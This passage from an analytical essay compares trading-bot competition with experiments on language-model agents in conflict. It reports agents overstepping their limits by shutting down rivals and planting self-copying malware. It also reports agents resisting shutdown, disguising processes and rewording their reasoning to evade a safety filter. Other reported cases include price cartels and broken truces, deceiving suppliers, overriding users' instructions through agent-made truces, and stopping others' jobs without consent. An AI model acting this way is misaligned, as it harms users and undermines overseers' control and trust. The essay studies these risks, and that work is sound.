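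Flashbots develops auctions for trading bots, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. But *Blockspace Under Pressure*, by a separate group (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Between March 2024 and June 2025, the gas these bots used on Base grew 184-fold, while all other gas use grew 11-fold.

Wang and colleagues explain the growth with a model in which anyone can send attempts and bots keep adding them until they no longer expect a profit. Suppose the trades available in one block are worth $10. If each attempt costs one cent, bots will send about 1,000 attempts. If the network raises the cost to ten cents, they will send about 100. Either way, they spend about as much as the trades are worth, but at the higher cost the network processes only a tenth as many attempts.

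Less of the profit probably disappears than the model predicts, because the model assumes that anyone can enter on equal terms. Flashbots traced more than 80% of the failed attempts on Base to just two operators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bots with better technology may keep some profit, like the firm in the earlier example that paid less for speed.

Wu and Öz's *To Wait or To Probe* gives the most detailed count. It covers Base from June 2025 to February 2026 and reports 21 million successful arbitrage trades and 986 million failed attempts. It also sorts the bots by how they searched.

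| How the bot searches | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a trade before sending the transaction | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 3 |
| Sends the transaction, then checks prices only where it will trade | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 3 |
| Sends the transaction, then searches many exchanges | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 192 |

In most of the failed attempts, about 950 million, the bot checked prices and stopped without trying to trade, so these were not lost races in the London study's sense. A rival may have taken the profit a moment earlier, or there may never have been a profit to take. The total therefore shows how much work the bots made the network do, but not how often they beat each other.

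Base changed its rules several times during the study. In July 2025, it began to divide each two-second block into parts lasting a fifth of a second, with little room in the early parts for transactions that search widely. Within four weeks, the share of active bots that searched this way fell from 63% to 25%. But the bots that still did so each sent more than four times as many attempts as before, so the total number of failures hardly changed. Failed attempts used much less gas after a few of the heaviest users left or cut back.

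Base also introduced a minimum fee, which it raised 25-fold in steps between December 2025 and February 2026. The share of bots that searched widely fell from 22% to 8%. Those that remained tended to find more valuable trades or to need fewer attempts. This fits Wang and colleagues' model better than the response to the July change does, because a fee raises the cost of every additional attempt. However, some of the increases coincided with a fall in trading, so the fee may not be the only cause.

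### Do the bots keep prices in line?

Defenders of trading bots say that the bots keep prices consistent between markets. A decentralised exchange that calculates prices only from its own reserves needs traders to keep its price correct by buying when it is too low and selling when it is too high. When arbitrage fails, prices can diverge, as they did in the flash crash of 2010, when the E-mini became more than 1% cheaper than SPY.

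On stock exchanges, too, prices came into line sooner as programs got faster. The Grumpy Economist (2014), John Cochrane's economics blog, reports that price changes in the E-mini and SPY over a tenth of a second had no correlation in 2005 but a correlation of 0.5 by 2011. Fast firms may also help other traders directly. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements (2021)* cites an argument by Boyan Jovanovic and Albert Menkveld that a firm able to update its offers quickly faces less risk from news and is therefore willing to make more offers.

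These are good arguments for arbitrage, but weaker ones for racing to do it. If the winner of a typical race in London had not taken part, the runner-up would have made the same trade 46 millionths of a second later, a delay hardly any investor would have noticed. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade was losing money one second later, so the race had not moved the price in a direction that lasted. The six firms that won most of the races did 80% of the trading against old offers, but supplied only 42% of the old offers that were taken. In the races, at least, they took more offers than they supplied.

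On Base, successful trades, which brought prices into line, used 1.3% of the network's gas, while failed attempts used 20.9%, or 16 times as much. Some of that searching was useful. When two new tokens began trading in September 2025, bots that searched widely carried out an unusually large share of the arbitrage in them, probably because other bots had not yet added the tokens to their lists. Within weeks, the more selective bots had taken over most of the trade. A better test of the defence would be whether prices on Base drifted further apart as the minimum fee drove out the bots that searched blindly. If they didn't, most of the failed attempts had done nothing for other traders.

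## Language-model agents with conflicting tasks, 2025 and 2026

The bots that search for trades on Base waste much of the network's capacity, but they cannot shut each other down. Language-model agents did shut each other down in the turf-war experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic staged that fight, and most of the other evidence on agents with conflicting tasks also comes from simulations, but the company has recorded a similar fight that nobody planned.

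### Three agents and one server

Each of the three agents worked on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run programs. A fourth machine held the Python backend of an application, the part that runs on a server. Each agent had to rewrite this backend in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Only one version could replace the original, so at most one agent could fully succeed. Each run lasted four hours.

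The first damage may have been accidental, since an agent that put its own version into service would have replaced a rival's, and the rival would not have known why its work was gone. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rivals' programs and stopped them, disabled rivals' accounts, and planted harmful code that seemed to come from another agent. Anthropic describes some of these programs as increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself.

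Agents responded to each defence with a new trick. In one run with the model Opus 4.6, the TypeScript agent had a watchdog program guarding its version. A rival planned to make its own Rust version report itself as TypeScript so the watchdog would leave it alone. Such tricks also made the original mistake harder to correct. An agent that finds a disguised program attacking its work has good reason to think somebody is working against it, even if the conflict began only with incompatible requests.

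### How the fights ended

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, for example by locking their accounts. It ended in passivity if all but one agent gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or settle in some other way. The remaining runs ended without a settlement.

About 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

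The figure for Mythos 5 overstates how peaceful its agents were. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by locking out its rivals, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic classified runs by their final outcome, so it counted these as truces. During the lockout, the other agents depended on the winner to change its mind. One Mythos Preview agent described revoking the others' access as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but thought it might be better than a war that made the server unusable.

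Anthropic suggests that to settle a conflict, agents must be able to consider what the other agents are trying to do and be willing to stop when instructions are unclear. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating to carry out their own instructions.

Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, so they had no reason to fight. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were merged and many conflicted with each other. So the models that fought longest also worked together badly when they shared a goal. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had far fewer such conflicts, mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Working in separate files suits a game with many parts,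 but it cannot help three agents who all have to replace the same program.

### A fight that nobody staged

Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the turf-war test, but does not identify the case. The most likely candidate appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The *System Card*, published two months before the experiment, also uses the phrase "multiagent turf wars".

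In that incident, Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems. By mistake, some of them started in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call outside software. Many shut down the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They gave their processes misleading names, started decoys, and wrote scripts that removed duplicate processes. Some wrongly thought a safety filter was reacting to particular words in their reasoning, so they decided to use different words.

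These agents got in each other's way because they shared a workspace. As far as Anthropic's description shows, their tasks were compatible. The incident is therefore more like botnets competing for a device than like the test with three programming languages, and it is weak evidence about what agents do in real use when two people give them contradictory orders. But it suggests that a fight can start with much less provocation than there was in Anthropic's test.

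The monitoring that found the incident covered most of Anthropic's internal use of the model, including ordinary work and evaluations, and found only one such fight. Anthropic put attempts to get around restrictions at less than 0.01% of the model's responses, and fights between agents were rarer still. But most agents never share a working directory by accident, so they have no chance to fight. Estimating how likely agents are to fight when they do share one would also require counting the times they shared one without fighting.

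### Whose interests did a truce serve?

Agents that reached a truce in the staged experiment often apologised in text files or in the notes on their changes. They removed their malicious programs, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly" while its peers had "behaved with integrity". Such a truce lets people choose the programming language, but nobody gets a finished program in the meantime.

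In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the best one. In the case Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, choosing a measure because it favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

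A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), states the problem in its title. Suppose, using invented figures, that each user values a working program in their own language at 10 points, one in another language at 4, and a server that keeps breaking at 0. Any settlement is then worth 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 points in total, and even the losers do better than in an endless fight. But if the TypeScript user values a TypeScript version at 30, because the company's staff can maintain only that language, choosing TypeScript is worth 38 points and choosing Rust is still worth 18. A speed contest cannot reveal this difference, but asking the users probably would.

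Whether an agent should concede depends on who the users are. A company whose employees are the users needs only one version and may be glad that the agents settled quickly. But if the users are separate customers, the agents have given away something that belonged to those customers. No real users lost anything in the experiment, but Anthropic's 98% includes truces that the agents decided on themselves, so it does not measure how often they left the decision to people. Anthropic also worries about agents making such decisions themselves, and presents the performance contest as an example of autonomy at the expense of human oversight.

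Truces may also be easier between copies of one model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models acted with apparent concern for other AI models, for example by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models from their own family than for other models. If the agents in the turf war recognised each other as copies, this preference could have helped them make peace. Anthropic has not published a version of the turf-war test with agents from different developers, which would show how much the preference mattered.

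### A flooded queue and matching prices

Agents can ruin a shared system without attacking each other. In another staged experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. By comparison, the trading bots that searched most widely on Base failed 192 times for each success.

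In a simplified queue that picks requests at random, an agent can get more places by sending more requests. If ten agents each send one request a second, each gets 10% of the places. If one of them sends two a second instead, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If all ten send two, each is back to 10%, and the system has twice as many requests to handle. Every agent then has the same reason to double its requests again.

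Agents running the same model tend to find the same shortcut at the same time, which makes such a rush more sudden. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch, a separate working copy of the code. In a group of people, some would probably be slow to notice the shortcut or reluctant to use it, which would give the others time to agree on a rule. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum could help agents agree on one, but only if they are inclined to cooperate.

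Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Copies of one model could in principle use their similarity to cooperate, since each can expect the other to make the same choice. The agents could also talk to each other, but they still all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

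When the agents sold goods, their similarity may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate over a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of prices to match each other to the cent.

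The private messages are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence. Under fierce competition, sellers with the same costs would also charge matching prices, close to what they paid. Comparing prices with costs would help distinguish collusion from competition, as would a forced price cut like the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic describes the silent matching as collusion but reports no such price cut. As with the GPT-4 agents described earlier, using copies of one model may have made matching easier, but sellers who can exchange messages do not need this advantage.

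### Cartels and broken promises in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents from rival developers have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which agents run competing vending machines. Each game covers a simulated year at one location and is designed to put the agents under pressure. In a test of Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*.

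Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July 2026 vending-machine game between Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agents could email each other under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models, but not which model used which name. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

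The incentive to cheat was large. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one charges $2.14 while the others keep their promise, it sells all 300 and makes $192.

Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, reasoning that Sol had competed without committing fraud. When Opus 5 also went down to $2.14, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a penalty. The management gave every complaint the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. A real business would usually have someone to answer such a complaint, so the test measures what agents do when nobody enforces the rules.

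Opus 5 also abandoned 11 truces, while the GPT model abandoned two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. Unlike a truce between programmers, a price truce between vending machines raises what customers pay. Customers benefit when an agent breaks it, so an agent that keeps its word to its rivals is not necessarily behaving well.

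Sol finished the July game first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. These balances don't support a news headline that credited Opus 5's collusion with winning the year-long simulation. Opus 5 did lead the ranking in Vending-Bench 2, a separate test in which each model runs its business without rival agents.

### What training changed

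The behaviour has varied between models. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena. Anderson writes that such behaviour disappeared with Opus 4.8, after Anthropic left out training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, which it blamed for the behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the earlier deception or power-seeking, but found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors.

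Opus 4.8 also made less money. A developer that wants its models to do well in business therefore has a reason to restore such training or find another way to make them tougher negotiators. The next model, Fable 5, returned to the old tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a game against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

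These results cannot prove that the training Anthropic removed caused the earlier behaviour, because many things change between one model and the next. But they show that an improvement in one model may not last. Anthropic's choices cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model proposed the $2.15 agreement.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion between these three models in the most recent Arena games. This looks like an improvement, but the models played only four games. If they normally colluded in one game out of four, there would still be about a 32% chance (0.75^4) of seeing no collusion in four games. All three models did deceive their suppliers. For example, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented past prices.

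Models may also behave differently because they recognise a simulation. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* reported Andon Labs' finding that Fable 5.2 had recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, the model suspected a trap. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. A model that treats rivals as part of a test might be more willing to cheat them because it believes they aren't real, or less willing because it believes it is being watched. In different tests, Anthropic altered Mythos 5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, and saw no dramatic change in its behaviour.

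Training agents to cooperate also has risks. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on a cybersecurity test cooperated in a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) cites an estimate of about 700 agents involved. According to Anderson, developers face a difficult balance, because agents that learn to take orders from other agents may join in too readily when a group misbehaves, while those that learn to stick to their own task may fight anyone who gets in the way. Rewarding each agent for its share of a joint result could also cause trouble, because agents might claim credit for others' work or hide their own to prevent copying.

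### Agents that serve different people

People's requests usually conflict less sharply than those in Anthropic's turf war. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated everyday cases in which several users wanted part of the same limited resource but could compromise. It compared a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages with a single agent that served everyone.

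In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers needed AI computing from a shared overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes tested and accepted before a deadline. A third was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get an appointment only if somebody moved a routine one. The results for two of Anthropic's models were:

| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
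|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For the budget and the queue, the percentages measure how much of the best possible value the agents achieved. For the clinic, they measure how often the agents both booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who had to move.

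The poor results came less from outright conflict than from agents failing to act. When agents shared a budget, many did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and the proportion of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. An agent that serves one patient has to interfere with another's appointment to help, whereas a single agent serving both has to weigh their needs itself.

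In a fourth setting, groups of users shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured this request about twice as often as a team of agents did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. Timing seems to have caused much of the trouble. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. A real group order could have the same problem, since the delivery company DoorDash already lets several people's agents add to one cart.

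More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents in the clinic did better without direct messages, succeeding in 81.0% of cases instead of 69.5%, probably in part because they could still read shared patient notes. More specific remedies worked. When the researchers blocked an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. Adding a team leader to set priorities helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 team's result from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

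### Stopping another agent's job to free capacity

The computing-budget setting is also the closest controlled test of whether an agent will end a competing process to free resources. In one version, four users had 92 jobs that together needed 288 million tokens, the small units of text that language models process, but the budget allowed only 100 million. The software let any agent stop or shrink any user's job, so agents could do so without breaking into the system.

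GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. An AI judge decided whether the other side had consented, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgement, so the exact rates are uncertain. Errors by the judge probably can't explain a difference as large as the one between several times per run and never.

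Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, possibly because agents stopped less important work to make room for more important work. For example, if an agent stops a job worth 5 points to free up budget for one worth 20, the group gains 15 points, but one user loses a job without being asked. As in the performance contest between Mythos 5 agents, a better outcome for the group can leave individual users worse off. Opus 5's teams spread the results more evenly between users than teams of Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did, but they achieved less than half as much as a single Opus 5 agent.

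Opus 5's restraint may also depend on the situation. In the budget test, it worked alongside colleagues who used the same resources. In Vending-Bench Arena, where it had competitors and a profit target, it broke more truces than its rivals did. An operator therefore cannot safely assume that an agent that leaves other people's jobs alone will show the same restraint in a market.

Tests of other models also suggest that ability alone does not determine how an agent treats others. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from several developers in simulations of dangerous behaviour. One group of tests covered "malicious competition", in which an agent could gain an advantage by undermining other agents. An attempt counted only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and a monitoring program missed it.

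Across all the simulations, GPT-5.2 did this relatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, although the two had similar capabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models evaded monitoring. They also scored each model on separate tests of its motives, its capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. This combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. But those rates cover several kinds of danger, and the researchers designed the simulations around the same three factors, so it is less certain that the score would predict which agents start a fight when they meet by accident, as the Mythos 5 agents did in their shared directory.

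## How far the older contests predict the behaviour of AI agents

Operators cannot yet predict from tests of individual models which agents will fight when they meet by accident. The older contests offer another basis for prediction, but people draw different lessons from them. Some think competition itself produces aggressive programs. Others blame the people who ran the programs, the rules of the places where the programs met, or how fast the programs reacted. Language-model agents may also differ too much from earlier programs for the comparison to help.

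If quarrels between operators caused the fights, AI agents working for one company should rarely fight each other. If the rules caused the fights, the same agents should behave well on some platforms and badly on others, depending on the rules.

### From computational markets to multi-agent risks

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, asked whether large systems of interacting programs should work like nature or like a market. Animals take food by force, so evolution favours what the paper calls "teeth and armor". In a market without theft, a program can get what it needs only by offering something in return, so the best strategy is to be "productive and wary", selling useful things honestly and checking what it buys. Human societies need police to deter theft, but software could make theft impossible.

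The comparison starts with a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that betrayed each other got 1 each. If only one betrayed, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

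Suppose a share p of the programs play Tit for Tat, the rest always betray, and each game lasts 200 moves. Their average scores per game are:

Tit for Tat: 600p + 199(1 − p)

Always betray: 204p + 200(1 − p)

In a 200-move game, Tit for Tat scores higher on average than constant betrayal once the share of players using it, p, exceeds 1/397, or about 0.25%. If each game lasts only one move, Tit for Tat averages 3p and betrayal averages 5p + (1 − p), so betrayal always scores higher. Two strains of malware competing for a router were closer to the one-move game, because neither could recognise the other later or return a favour.

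In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as some Wikipedia bots did. In conflict, agents with partly opposed goals end up worse off than they needed to be. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as the pricing programs did. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' goals, not from a lack of skill. If so, the fights between botnets are a better guide to future agents than the Wikipedia bots' miscoordination.

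Several recent works broadly agree that interacting agents need more attention, but they are not fully independent. Joel Leibo helped write both this report and the 2026 paper by Trivedi and others discussed below. Gillian Hadfield worked on this report and co-wrote the survey of AI agents in the economy.

### Does competition breed aggression?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems even if some developers build unselfish ones. The paper calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it.

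The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions that natural selection needs: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes or reproduction, so natural selection can apply to software.

Botnets seem to fit. Strains differed, new ones reused old code, and routines for removing rivals became standard within a few years. But criminals copied those routines deliberately, which looks more like design than natural selection. Hendrycks accepts imitation as a form of inheritance and gives the example of web browsers that copied Chrome. The Price equation, which the paper cites as the mathematical basis of the argument, shows how much difference deliberate copying can make:

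change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is 1 for a strain that removes rivals and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the number of new strains people derive from a strain, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures how much faster the aggressive strains spread. The second measures how much people change the code when they derive new strains (Δz).

In an invented example, 20 of 100 malware strains remove rivals. Each of these leads to three new strains, and each of the other 80 leads to one. If nobody changes the code, 60 of the 140 new strains remove rivals, or 43%. If programmers copy a removal routine into half of the other 80 new strains, the share is 100 of 140, or 71%. Faster spread then accounts for a little under 23 percentage points of the increase from 20%, and deliberate copying for a little under 29.

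Copying can therefore speed up the process that Hendrycks describes. But the second term consists of people's decisions and can also be negative. SpyEye's seller stopped treating Zeus as a competitor once he was supporting both products, and TDL4's operators installed other criminals' malware for payment. Nor was aggression always necessary for success. In 2018, the largest strain of Mirai shared thousands of devices with rivals because of an uncorrected mistake in its code. The botnet record supports the claim that useful aggression spreads, but not the claim that it spreads regardless of what the makers intend.

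Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection directly to language models. Agents played a game in which they could gain by cooperating, and each new generation could inherit successful strategies. Agents using Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Those using GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those using Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. The selection pressure was the same for all three, so the models' initial tendencies also affected the results. These models are now old, but initial tendencies could matter for their successors too.

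The best evidence for Hendrycks's argument comes from the vending-machine simulations. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, and its successor, Fable 5, returned to the old tactics. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and Anthropic has not said that commercial pressure caused the change.

Hadfield and Koh summarise an extreme theoretical case of selection, a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from normal ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Infected routers come close to meeting the model's main condition, that mutants are hard to detect, because router owners rarely notice the malware. A company that tests its agents before using them has a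 better chance of spotting a mutant.

### Programs as their operators' weapons

Much of the malware record describes fights between people. The programmers behind Netsky and Bagle read each other's code and wrote replies. SpyEye's buyers chose whether to remove Zeus, and the sellers ended that rivalry with an agreement. On this reading, anyone predicting a contest between AI agents should look at who runs the agents and what those people stand to gain.

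Better agents could make the operators' choices matter more. Hadfield and Koh point out that people have long gained an advantage by sending a stubborn negotiator, and could choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human's. They warn of a race to the bottom in which users choose such uncompromising agents that the benefits of a deal disappear.

Suppose two users' agents have $100 to divide. Ordinary agents split it equally. A tough agent demands a fixed larger share, which an ordinary agent accepts, but two tough agents never reach a deal. If one user is sure to send an ordinary agent, the other should send a tough one. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable solution is for both to choose at random, with these results:

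| A tough agent's demand | Chance that a user sends a tough agent | Deals that fail | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48.00 |
| $75 | 50% | 25% | $37.50 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18.00 |

Two ordinary agents would give each user $50. Both users lose more when they can choose more extreme agents. Limiting what users can tell their agents to demand would help, but making the agents more obedient would not, because they already follow their instructions perfectly.

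Conflicting interests cannot explain the clashes that nobody planned. Neither bookseller wanted a $23.7 million price, and the developers of Mathbot and FrescoBot had no real disagreement. Conflicting interests are least able to explain why Mythos 5 agents shut each other down after being started in the same directory by mistake. One company ran all the agents, their tasks were apparently compatible, and the company gained nothing from the shutdowns.

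People still contributed to that fight, since someone put the agents in the same place and Anthropic had trained them. But knowing what the operator wanted would not have helped predict it. The remedies also differ, since arrests ended SpyEye's business, while separate workspaces would have prevented the fight between the agents.

### The rules of the shared environment

If a failure can occur without hostile programs or operators, the cause may lie in the rules under which the programs interact. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three restaurant-booking systems that each do their job well, making phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stay empty in restaurants that are officially full.

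The paper blames a common way of building AI, which it calls solipsistic. Developers train and test a system as if the world would stay the same once people start using it. But others respond to the system, and their responses change its environment or its rewards. The paper calls this "endogenous non-stationarity". It defines the "train-test-deploy gap" of a policy π, a system's way of choosing actions, as:

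Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the policy's performance on past data, and J_deploy is its performance after others have responded. Policies are self-undermining when the change that most improves performance on past data makes performance in use worse. If θ stands for the settings that determine the policy, the condition is:

∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0

For example, suppose a fraud operation sends θ thousand fake advertising views an hour, and past data show earnings of $10 per thousand. As the volume grows, filters reject a larger share of the fake views, rising by 10 percentage points for each extra thousand an hour. The operation then earns 10θ(1 − θ/10), or 10θ − θ², dollars an hour.

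| Fake views per hour | Earnings predicted from past data | Share rejected | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $20 | 20% | $16 |
| 5,000 | $50 | 50% | $25 |
| 8,000 | $80 | 80% | $16 |

The proof splits the effect of a small increase in θ into two parts. With the filters held fixed, the operation earns an extra 10 − θ dollars per additional thousand views, but the filters' response reduces that gain by θ dollars. The two effects cancel at θ = 5, or 5,000 views an hour. Above that rate, sending more reduces the operation's earnings, although it still looks better based on past data.

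The result assumes that other people's responses harm the system enough to outweigh its direct gain. Some older cases meet this condition. 3ve's growth drew investigators' attention, and the mutual fund's algorithm in 2010 sold faster as other programs resold its contracts. But a response can also help the program that provoked it, so a system that optimises alone can harm others without undermining itself. When an Amazon seller raised its price at night and rivals' programs followed, the seller gained and the customers lost.

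Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition will stop agents from treating others badly only if the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and have time to punish bad behaviour before the damage builds up. They are replying to people who expect users to abandon agents that behave badly. AI systems may be anonymous, and their operators can retrain them or hide behind other companies. The Tit for Tat calculation shows how much repeated meetings matter.

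The trading record is the best evidence that rules shape contests. Bots looking for similar profits raced to be fastest on stock exchanges, bid against each other on Ethereum and flooded Base with failed attempts. A public blockchain also resembles the market that Miller and Drexler wanted, because software protects ownership and prevents counterfeiting. In *Markets and Computation*, a companion paper, they predicted that such rules would encourage programs to compete to be good partners. Sandwich bots instead profited from other people's orders without stealing anything. Miller and Drexler did expect fraud to survive, but thought careful buyers would gradually drive it out. The Salmonella token still fooled bots that didn't take enough care.

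Agents under the same rules can still behave differently. In the test with a shared computing budget, the rules let every agent stop other agents' jobs, but whether an agent did so depended on its model.

### Rules where nobody is in charge

An exchange can pause trading, Wikipedia can block a bot, and Base can raise its fees, but no one has similar control over the world's home routers. Internet providers, manufacturers and the police each have partial control, which one provider's clean-up in Colombia shows can be enough locally. But whoever controls access may use it for their own benefit. The manufacturer that sold infected TV boxes prevented conflict between criminal groups by selling access to all of them, which harmed the boxes' owners.

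Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI systems need redesigning even though laws and regulators already exist, because a capable AI system can search the rules for gaps faster than regulators can close them. They want developers to build rules for living together into AI systems from the start, along with reputation systems, penalties and ways to revise the rules. These measures resemble the arrangements communities have used to manage shared fisheries or pastures. But a reputation is useful only if an agent cannot drop it and return under another name, so somebody has to issue identities that others trust.

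Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, stagger model updates or limit how many agents interact at once. This could work for power grids or stock markets, where a regulator already has authority. On the open internet, the closest substitute for a regulator may be the AI developers. A few companies supply the models behind a large share of agents, so an agreement between them could cover many agents even without a central platform. It would not bind people who run modified copies of freely downloadable models, who may include the operators most likely to start a conflict.

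### Speed, close links and a "flash war"

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that such weapons could start a "flash war" by reacting to each other, much as trading algorithms cause flash crashes. Exchanges can stop trading when prices move too fast, but a battlefield has no authority that can pause the fighting.

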